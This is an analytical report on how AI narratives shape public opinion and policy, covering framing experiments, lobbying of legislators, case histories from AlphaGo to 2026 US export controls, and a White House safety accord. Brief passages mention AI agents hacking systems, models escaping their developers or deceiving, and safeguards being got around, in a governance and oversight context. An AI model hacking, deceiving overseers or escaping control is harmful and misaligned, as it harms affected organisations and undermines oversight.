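People can worry about both bias and extinction, but a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings on AI has to divide its time between them. If it gives catastrophic risk seven days instead of three, the time left for bias, jobs and surveillance falls from seven days to three. This could happen even if every voter cared as much about those subjects as before, for example if a few advisers persuaded the chair without any public involvement.

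Distraction is not inevitable at this level either. Alarm about extinction might lead the committee to hold twenty days of hearings instead of ten, leaving more time for every issue. Hoes and Gilardi measured attitudes, not how institutions divide their time and money, so their result can't be used to determine whether such alarm takes time away from other issues or adds to it.

Governments gave catastrophic risk more attention in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the subject reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the president's lectern in the European Parliament. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects connected to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national processes could better address problems such as bias.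 A summit may also be a sensible place to spend most of the time on dangers that no country can handle alone.

Other lawmakers kept working on present harms. During the second half of 2023, members of the US Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and privacy. Introducing a bill takes little effort, though, so the number of bills is weak evidence of what members prioritised. In Britain, the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

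Some funding for work on AI's present harms increased. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after months of publicity about the risk of extinction from AI, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI that focused mainly on present harms.

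These grants count against the claim that fear of catastrophe quickly drained money from such work. They don't show that the fear had no effect, because the grants might have been larger without it. And the Ford Foundation already cared about present harms, so it was unlikely to be distracted. A better test would track spending by universities and public research agencies that fund both kinds of work, to see whether the share going to bias or labour fell as the share going to catastrophic risk rose.

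There is less evidence about the media. Hoes and Gilardi cite research suggesting that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes, but this doesn't show that such stories replaced others. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the publicity about extinction in spring 2023 than before it, though interest in almost everything about AI was growing. Researchers could use the newspaper archive that Anthis and colleagues collected to compare coverage of bias and labour before and after that spring. They would need to measure both the number of articles and their share of all AI coverage, because the number could rise while the share fell.

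The critics have therefore not shown that fear of catastrophe took attention or money away from present harms in general. There is reasonably good evidence against a sudden collapse in either, but much less evidence about whether work on present harms grew more slowly than it would have otherwise.

### Which messages raise support for rules

Researchers often measured beliefs about AI but rarely reported a clear effect on support for rules.

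| Message | Effect on belief | Effect on support for policy |
|---|---|---|
| Long article on AI's risks | Expectations 0.80 points worse on a seven-point scale | Importance of regulation up 0.21 points on a seven-point scale |
| Long article on AI's benefits | Expectations 0.40 points better on a seven-point scale | No detectable effect on regulation |
| AI is good for the environment | More optimism about AI's environmental effects | Less support for regulation, more for subsidies |
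| Headlines about catastrophe | Belief that AI could cause one up 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale | Measured, but absent from the main results |
| Explanations of bias | Changes of up to about 7 per cent in understanding | Measured, but no effect shown |
| Musk's warning about an arms race | Not reported | 27 per cent less agreement with more military investment |

The numbers in the table are not directly comparable because the scales and questions differ. Even so, warnings about several concrete harms have the clearest evidence of increasing demand for regulation, though the increase was small. The ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues suggests that jobs and children would be good subjects for such warnings, but their test did not measure changes in support for a rule.

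Hoes and Gilardi's results also weaken part of Trippenbach's explanation. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern, but if people simply rejected reminders of death, the headlines should have had no effect or made people more dismissive. The low ranking of existential risk may still be right, because a message can change what people believe without being the one they find most compelling.

Messages may have only small effects on support for AI regulation because that support is already high, and people who already strongly agree can't report any more agreement in a survey. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In all seven countries, average agreement that AI requires regulation was well above the middle of the scale.

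Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment, but they varied the policy rather than the message. They showed people pairs of invented proposals and randomly decided whether each one put safety or innovation first, put government or companies in charge, and worked nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, choosing such proposals about 56 per cent of the time. This effect was about four times as large as that of either of the other two features. It was in the same direction in every country, although it was not statistically significant in China.

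The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't change how risky anyone thought AI was, so their finding doesn't show that a frame which makes AI seem riskier will also make people want more safety. General caution may lead some people both to fear AI and to prefer strict rules, in which case making others more afraid wouldn't necessarily make them want stricter rules. The *Science Communication* experiment did change people's beliefs about risk, and support for regulation rose much less than those beliefs did.

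The researchers also found that people with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety less strongly than others. Many AI policymakers probably belong to that group, so a message's average effect on the public may be a poor guide to its effect on policymakers.

### Belief, priority and political action

Frames can change what people believe about AI, at least for a few minutes. They sometimes also change support for a policy, but usually by less. The experiments provide little evidence on whether frames make people care more about AI than about other issues, and even less on whether people then act.

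The more serious gap is priority, because many people who want AI regulated may care more about other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They suggest connecting AI to problems people already care about. This is plausible, but their own focus groups are a reason to doubt it. Participants cared a great deal about losing their jobs to AI, but they rarely connected this to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

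The best evidence of a change in public priorities comes from reactions to events. Public searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the statement on extinction and the British summit, then rose in late August 2025 when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. The timing suggests that a story about an identifiable victim can raise public interest when general warnings do not. But a search takes almost as little effort as a survey answer, so it is limited evidence of what people prioritize. The rise was also a reaction to real deaths and a lawsuit, which framing alone could not have produced.

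Hoes and Gilardi tried to measure action by asking people about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development, but their main published results cover only beliefs about what AI can do, how likely the outcomes are and how large their impact would be. A stronger test would be to send different letters to randomly chosen neighbourhoods and count petition signatures or calls to representatives a month later. Some neighbourhoods would get letters from both sides, since real campaigns have opponents.

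A campaign that raises support for AI regulation may not matter to a politician unless voters also make the issue a priority. In a hypothetical district with 100,000 voters, 70,000 want AI regulated, but the incumbent opposes regulation and expects to win by 2,000 votes. An article that persuades another 3,000 people to favour regulation won't worry the incumbent if they all vote on the economy. If a different article led just 1,500 of the incumbent's voters who already favour regulation to switch to the challenger over AI, the margin would change by 3,000 and the incumbent would lose. A survey that measured only support for regulation would count the first article as a success and the second as a failure.

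## Whether narratives reach lawmakers and change laws

A story about AI can change the law by persuading lawmakers, even if it doesn't change voters' minds. Legislators and officials hear such stories directly from researchers, companies and campaigners, often in private. The effect is hard to measure because researchers can't randomly assign briefings to ministers, and ministers seldom explain afterwards what convinced them.

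### Emails to state legislators

One experiment avoided part of this problem. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators in late 2021. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the best-looking result.

The researchers sent six versions of the email at random. Some told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails gave only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each kind came in two frames, one about economic and geopolitical competition and one about ethics. In their account of the study, Schiff and Schiff mention a story about growing competition between the US and China, and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.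 The emails also invited legislators to a webinar. The researchers counted who clicked on the links and who registered for the webinar or attended it.

Expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent over the control emails, and stories increased it by 34 per cent. These are relative increases, so the number of extra responses depends on how many control offices responded. Suppose, for illustration, that 240 out of 2,400 did. Then about 307 would have responded to expert information and 322 to a story. That gap could easily arise by chance, so the researchers reasonably conclude that stories did as well as expertise but no better.

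The control emails offered a link to an organisation's website, whereas the others offered something to read about AI, so part of the increase may have come from legislators preferring messages with some content. The comparison between stories and expert information is fairer, and its result is more surprising because governments spend heavily on task forces and fellowships to bring in technical expertise.

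Legislators responded much more in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed an AI law. They responded to the ethical frame as much as to the economic one, whatever their party. That may no longer be true. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT was released, and *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines how American AI policymaking lost its early appearance of bipartisanship.

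The experiment measured attention, which is the first step from a story to a change in the law. An aide may have clicked on the link, and a legislator may attend a webinar in order to argue with it. The political scientist Adam Zelizer studied something closer to a vote in an experiment he describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He met about 75 legislators in a Southern state and briefed each of them on four real bills, chosen at random from 16, to see whether the briefing changed their positions. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with stories about AI. A researcher could brief some legislators with a story about a wrongful arrest, brief others with error rates, and record how both groups voted on a facial recognition bill.

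### What a case history has to show

Evidence that narratives shaped existing laws has to come from history. It is easy to find a story that circulated before almost any law, so the timing alone is weak evidence of influence. A stricter test has four parts.

1. The narrative came first. A story that officials adopted after the decision can only have justified it.
2. The decision-makers' own documents use it. A newspaper may have been full of a story that the drafters ignored.
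3. It explains details that interests do not. If a company would have wanted the same clause for money, the clause is poor evidence for the story.
4. The historian has weighed rival causes, such as an accident, an election or a legal tool that happened to be available.

Chatham House, a British think tank, treats framing as one of several linked factors that determine whether a crisis leads to effective governance. The others are who has authority, whether institutions already have ways to coordinate, and whether the main actors' incentives align. A frame might matter a great deal in one crisis and hardly at all in another where nobody had the power to act on it.

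### From a game of Go to chip factories

The longest causal chain Boine traces begins in Seoul in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. More than 200 million people watched. Go was one of the four arts that ancient Chinese scholars had to master, so the result meant a great deal in China. Before AlphaGo played Ke Jie in May 2017, Chinese authorities ordered the media not to cover the match live, according to a leaked directive. China's national AI plan followed in July.

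The chain continued in the United States, where an October 2018 article in *Wired* described an "AI Cold War" with China. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, warned that the country was unprepared and relied too heavily on Taiwanese chips. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided 52 billion dollars in subsidies for chip manufacturing. Congress also authorised up to 2 billion dollars a year in military grants for Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

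The evidence is weakest for the first link, between the Go matches and the plan. The match against Ke Jie came only two months before the plan, too late to have inspired all of it, though the 2016 match was early enough. The main source for the link is Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist whose 2018 book came out after the plan. He knew the Chinese industry well, but Boine cites no Chinese official or draft that connects the plan to Go. The censorship shows that officials cared how the match looked, but they may have wanted to protect national pride or to deny publicity to Google, whose services they blocked.

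Lee's account also helped spread the story in the United States. The *Wired* article cited him when it connected AlphaGo to Chinese investment in AI, and the commission later wrote that a computer's victory at Go had "shocked other nations into action". That sentence is good evidence that the story had reached an official American body, but it can't confirm what happened in Beijing, because the commissioners may have been repeating Lee.

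Boine also says that a leaked White House presentation on 5G networks took a phrase from China's plan when it warned that Beijing would grab the "commanding heights" of information. But Lenin used the phrase about the Soviet economy in 1922, and people have used it about economic power ever since, so its appearance in both documents is weak evidence that the presentation took it from the plan.

The American part of the causal chain is better documented, but it also has stronger competing explanations. The commission's warning about Taiwan mentions natural disasters as well as hostile governments, and an earthquake could cut off the supply of chips even if China and the United States were on good terms. In 2021 a shortage of ordinary chips stopped production at car factories in several countries, which gave Congress a reason unrelated to AI to subsidise chipmaking. The United States had also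 been selling weapons to Taiwan for decades before AlphaGo. Cold War language may have added urgency, but supply-chain risk and an old commitment to Taiwan can explain most of what Congress did.

The commission cited research from OpenAI and assumed that computing power would determine who led in AI. This belief explains the concern about the most advanced chips better than a general rivalry with China does, because rivalry would be just as good a reason to worry about steel or ships.

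Finally, Boine argues that American threats to cut China off probably made it work harder to become self-reliant. She is right to call this only likely, since she again cites no Chinese source.

### Two beliefs in one European law

The EU's AI Act is a stronger case, because readers can compare the original proposal with the final text. The European Commission proposed regulating AI mainly by its use, and negotiators later added the duties for general-purpose models, along with their computation threshold.

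Boine traces the original part of the Act to the belief that AI is decision-making software. Besides the Amazon and Dutch cases, the drafters had read about facial recognition that matched members of the US Congress to criminals' photographs, and about Cambridge Analytica, which used data from millions of Facebook users to target political messages. The Act sets heightened requirements for AI in hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and asylum decisions, a list that Boine says "reads like a catalogue" of the scandals.

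The timing fits, since the Commission published the white paper behind the Act in 2020, after several years of scandals. But officials might have built a similar system without any scandals, by following habit. Boine herself calls the Act a product safety law, and the EU had long required manufacturers to check toys and machinery before sale. Habit explains why the Act requires checks, but the scandals explain its list better, because drafters working from the law on toys would have had no reason to include asylum decisions.

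The computation threshold passes more of the test. OpenAI's scaling results appeared in January 2020, well before negotiators needed a rule. The Act itself reflects the belief that more computation brings more danger, and that belief explains why the Act counts arithmetic operations. Interests don't explain that choice. Some governments may have wanted a high threshold to spare smaller developers, including European ones, and the number did cover only the most advanced models of the time. But lawmakers could have counted users instead, as the EU does when it decides which online platforms face its strictest rules.

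Convenience is a better rival explanation for the choice of training computation. A developer can estimate a model's training computation before releasing it, but nobody knows then how many users it will attract. There was also little evidence yet of how general-purpose models would affect people. Still, an easily measured number makes a sensible threshold only if it is related to the danger, and the safety researchers believed that training computation was. The Commission's later guidelines use the same measure, treating training computation above 10<sup>23</sup> operations as one sign that a model is general-purpose.

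Boine provides no record of the consultation and names no meeting or memo in which the safety researchers suggested the threshold. Fear of catastrophe does appear to have reached senior officials. The Carnegie Endowment's *Generative AI Poses Challenges for Europe* (2023) reports that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the Center for AI Safety's warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" in a speech that year, before negotiators had agreed on the final text. But the speech doesn't show why the negotiators chose that threshold.

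### Britain's turn to frontier risk

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government asked existing regulators to apply broad principles to AI and proposed no new law for the time being. By November it had held an international summit on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and set up an institute to test them. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) finds that the government changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity.

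The order of events supports her. The pause letter appeared in March and the statement on extinction at the end of May, and the government announced the summit about a week later. The frame also explains why catastrophe dominated the summit's roundtables on risk. A government worried about the AI that most people encountered at the time would have begun with hiring software or policing.

But the frame arrived at the same time as the technology. Cheung (2024) notes in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* that advances in generative AI had surprised even some experts. A government might have wanted to test such models after trying one, without reading any open letter. Other governments were also responding. In *Governance fix?*, Ulnicane (2025) examined the British summit alongside work by the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. She says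 these early efforts focused mainly on risks, in a summary for the ECPR, a European association of political scientists. ChatGPT's release could have produced this response in several places at once, but so could a narrative that crossed borders.

Political and commercial interests help to explain what Britain left out. The summit gave the prime minister a role on the world stage after Brexit, and Google DeepMind was based in London. A summit and a testing institute cost the companies little, and neither exposed them to fines. The threat frame seems to have shaped what the government talked about and tested, while the government's wish to attract AI companies may have determined how far it would go. To separate these two influences, a historian would need the advice officials gave ministers between March and June 2023.

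### The race as an argument against regulation

The race narrative is common in official US documents. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) studies how it is used to argue against rules. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override them.

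These statements show that lawmakers heard and repeated the narrative. They are much weaker evidence that it changed the law, because companies usually want fewer rules whether or not they have a foreign rival. The narrative gives opponents of regulation a patriotic reason for their position, but Abiri's sources also show politicians using the race to argue for safeguards. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned in 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party could set the rules for AI if America did not. Supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose to China without it, yet the Senate rejected the ban almost unanimously.

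Abiri makes a similar argument about China, with somewhat better evidence because it includes specific changes between a draft and a final text. In July 2023, Chinese regulators issued the final version of their rules for generative AI. They dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and an unrealistic clause on accuracy, but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Abiri accepts, however, that Beijing's deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer its motives. A wish for economic growth would explain the changes equally well.

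Most of Abiri's article is about whether the argument is right. He says it assumes that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow companies down, and that racing ahead makes a country safer. He disputes the first assumption by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself rapidly could reply that even a lead of a few months might be decisive. Because a false story can change a law as easily as a true one, settling that dispute would show whether deregulation is wise, but not why governments chose it.

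### The order of June 2026

The clearest sign of the race narrative in an American decision comes from an executive order that President Trump almost signed. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find complicated flaws in software and help exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that the order's original draft called on developers to give the government access to such models up to 90 days before release.

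Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but called it off, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On 2 June he signed a narrower version.

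In the preamble to *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump credits America's lead in AI partly to the country's refusal to burden companies with regulation. He then tells officials to develop a classified test of AI models' abilities in cyberattack and defence, and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". He gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to these models up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing.

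The timing and the president's own words fit the race narrative, which might also explain the change from 90 days to 30. But the people who reportedly called Trump may have had money at stake, and a shorter review suits them regardless of what happens in China. Outsiders cannot tell whether he would have refused them without the argument about America's lead, or accepted the argument without their calls.

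The order also shows how a specific event can push a larger narrative aside. Mythos could attack computers, and the order's definition of a covered model concerns only that ability. A drafter mainly afraid of losing control of AI would have included tests for deception or for models that escape their developers, and one concerned with present harms would have included discrimination.

### Eighteen days of export controls

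On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic about its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company would need a licence before giving any foreign person access, even one of its own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone.

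The Commerce Department sends letters of this kind privately, so the evidence is more scattered than for the executive order. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Bloomberg later published it. In an official letter dated 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick to explain his decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, then defended the decision at a House hearing, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

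The controls did not last long. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that talks with the company had made significant progress. On 30 June he announced on X that he had withdrawn the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

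Lutnick's stated reason comes from the race narrative. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* describes his concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. But the law may have required him to give this reason. One of the two legal powers he used allows the department to require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use by particular countries. A secretary with a different worry would have had to write much the same sentence to use this power. Decision-makers' documents are therefore weaker evidence of their motives when the law prescribes what the documents must contain.

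The stated reason for the controls, a fear of China and Russia, does not justify their scope, because Lutnick's letter also covered Canadians and Germans. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out this mismatch and adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. A fear of losing control of AI would not explain the scope either, because a model that is dangerous to use is also dangerous when Americans use it. Export law explains the scope better than either narrative, because the law distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, and a department that uses it in a hurry will restrict foreigners.

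Even that law may not have covered remote access. According to Mayer Brown, the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

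Several other causes could explain why Lutnick acted when he did. An American company had reportedly warned the government that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. Kessler would not say whether the warning came from Amazon's chief executive, and insisted that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Some people suspected a grudge against Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) describes how Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using the company's technology, after a long dispute over its military uses. But hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation, because DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit a new model to vetted partners. Hostility could still explain why Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

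Mueller, of the Internet Governance Project, thinks the Commerce Department did exactly what the executive order had ruled out. But the order's disclaimer about licensing applies only to its own scheme for frontier models, and another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, which Lutnick used. Mueller is right, however, that a company reading the preamble would hardly have expected such a letter ten days later. The letter also changed what "voluntary" meant. Kessler told the House that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit their models if they did not follow the order's route.

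### Documented links and inferred ones

| Case | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo and chip policy | A US commission cited the Go match and warned about Taiwanese chips before Congress acted | The match influenced China's plan, and Cold War language changed what Congress did |
| EU AI Act | The original proposal had no category for general-purpose models, and the final Act ties their strictest duties to computation | Believers in scaling persuaded the negotiators to choose that measure |
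| Britain in 2023 | The government turned to frontier risk after public warnings about extinction | The warnings mattered more than ChatGPT itself or the prime minister's ambitions |
| Race narrative in the US | Politicians and companies cited China when they opposed rules | They would have accepted more rules without the narrative |
| Order of June 2026 | Trump spoke of protecting America's lead when he refused to sign, and then signed a voluntary scheme | That argument weighed more with him than the people who called |
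| Export controls of June 2026 | Lutnick gave foreign military intelligence as his reason, and lifted the controls after talks with Anthropic | He acted because of that fear, and not because of the earlier dispute or a rival's warning |

In every case, the evidence that lawmakers used a narrative is stronger than the evidence that it changed what they did. The evidence of influence is strongest for the content of what was decided, such as how the AI Act measures danger or which subjects the British summit covered. The decision to act at all usually followed a more concrete event, most often the arrival of a new model that could do what earlier ones could not.

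Historians have the best chance of settling the case of the AI Act. The negotiators exchanged drafts, and some of their advisers could still say who first proposed counting computation and what other measures they rejected.

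## Whether agreed words become binding safeguards or replace them

On 29 September 2026, President Trump gave AI a new official name and signed an accord with the leaders of six technology companies on how to keep it safe. Neither text changed a statute. An institutional safeguard needs a named duty, someone who checks that it is met, and a consequence for breach. The two texts fall short of this in different ways.

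### The renaming order

In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The Hindustan Times, which printed the order in full, describes it as an attempt to improve public opinion of a technology that many Americans blame for higher electricity prices and lost jobs.

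There was little sign that the public wanted the change. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) cites a poll in which 53 per cent of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent "super intelligence". Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump had asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. "Artificial intelligence" was not an option in that vote.

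The new name covers the same systems as the old one because Trump kept the definition already in federal law. Business Today summarises that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A program that ranks loan applications fits that description, so a federal official should now call it Super Intelligence.

The order is fairly strong as a rule about words, because it sets an exact duty that officials have to follow. Trump named nobody to check compliance, but some agencies arranged their own checks. According to *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications*, naval commanders had 30 days to review their public releases and websites and report to a named office. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order contains no penalty for breach and imposes nothing on private companies,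 although on 8 October Trump posted that the White House considers people who use the old term to be "THE ENEMY".

In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The commission could press companies to use it through guidance and questions about their filings. It would probably need a formal rule and a cost-benefit analysis to bind them, and might then face a lawsuit over compelled speech, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

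The part of the order that could change the law gives Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence that reflects the capabilities the order describes, and to say whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. If Congress adopted a definition limited to the most capable systems and put it into every law that now mentions AI, the loan program might fall outside rules that currently cover it. A broader definition could bring new products under those laws. Arnold & Porter therefore advises companies to watch the process, even though the renaming changes very little for them.

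Kratsios's proposal was due by 28 November. By 4 December there was no public sign that he had submitted it, but the order doesn't require anyone to publish it, so he may have submitted it privately.

The new name could also complicate the debate about much more powerful systems. Several members of Congress want to ban "artificial superintelligence", by which they mean AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They would now have to explain that their ban would not cover everything the government calls Super Intelligence. They can define the difference in a bill, but not in a slogan or headline.

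### The accord

The accord is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
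2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the "super intelligence" accord, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

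The promise about hacking is the most specific duty in the accord and clearly responds to the break-ins of that summer. Much of the rest depends on the word "robust", which the signatories did not define. They did name a checker, which many ethics guidelines do not. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, so each company can apparently choose who examines it and how.

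Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit if the government accredited them, but her question is a good one. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law requires those audits, regulators license the auditors and set standards for them, and investors can sue over a negligent audit. California has started to build something similar for AI, with laws signed in October 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors.

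The accord had no timetable for nine weeks, until officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

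These dates make the accord easier to check, because from January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But their order is odd, because a company would hire an auditor a month before it had to have standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor could help write the standards, but would then be judging its own work. No company had named an auditor when the White House announced the dates.

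The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026), but existing law might provide one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated a broken privacy promise as deception. A company that advertised independent audits and never commissioned any might face a similar case. The FTC was already investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices.

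Voluntary commitments can also gain legal force through the courts. Arnold & Porter think they can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's computers in 2028 and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. If six leading companies had by then audited their controls for two years, the hospital could argue that a careful developer would have done the same. Commitments that carry no penalty could therefore help a court hold a developer liable, but only after someone had been harmed.

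Existing law can also hinder a voluntary agreement. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. A statute requiring the same standards would remove much of this legal risk, so even a company willing to act voluntarily has a reason to want one.

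### What Congress had in front of it

The signatories wrote that, over time, it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had already introduced a bill in June that would do much of this, the FRONTIER Act, and it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. It would require developers to report incidents, assess safety continually and submit to independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring.

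Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could order a company to stop developing or using a dangerous model, even internally. The accord has no comparable means of enforcement, so a company could ignore its auditor's findings and suffer only embarrassment.

By 1 December the bill had become stricter, but there was less agreement on it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting it to expand incident reporting and to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her version would override state laws only where they were weaker. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that she might go ahead without him. Any bill Congress does not pass before the new members take their seats in January has to start again.

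Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a bill that goes much further. The bill would create a new federal agency and pause advanced development until the agency has working rules. A company that evaded the ban could lose its legal existence, and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. The House version generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the same threshold that triggers extra duties in the EU's AI Act. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House and Senate versions had both gone to committee and neither had become law.

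The bill names a duty, a checker and a severe penalty, so it easily passes all three parts of the test. But the test doesn't cover whether a bill has become law, and this one protects nobody because Congress hasn't passed it. The accord has weaker terms, but six companies have at least agreed to do something by a set date.

Other bills would let victims enforce the rules by suing. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy want to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking by those agents, so that a hacked company could sue them. This approach needs no new agency, but it works less well when victims don't know what happened or can't afford a lawyer.

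### How earlier promises fared

The accord was the second set of safety promises American AI companies had made to a president. In July and September 2023 the Biden administration obtained commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have employees and outsiders try to break their models before release, to protect model weights from theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

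Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned those commitments into a scoring rubric and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

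A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have guarded its weights carefully and said nothing, partly because details of its security could help a thief. So the low score is better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security. The low score still matters for governance, because a promise outsiders can't check gives them little reason to trust the company.

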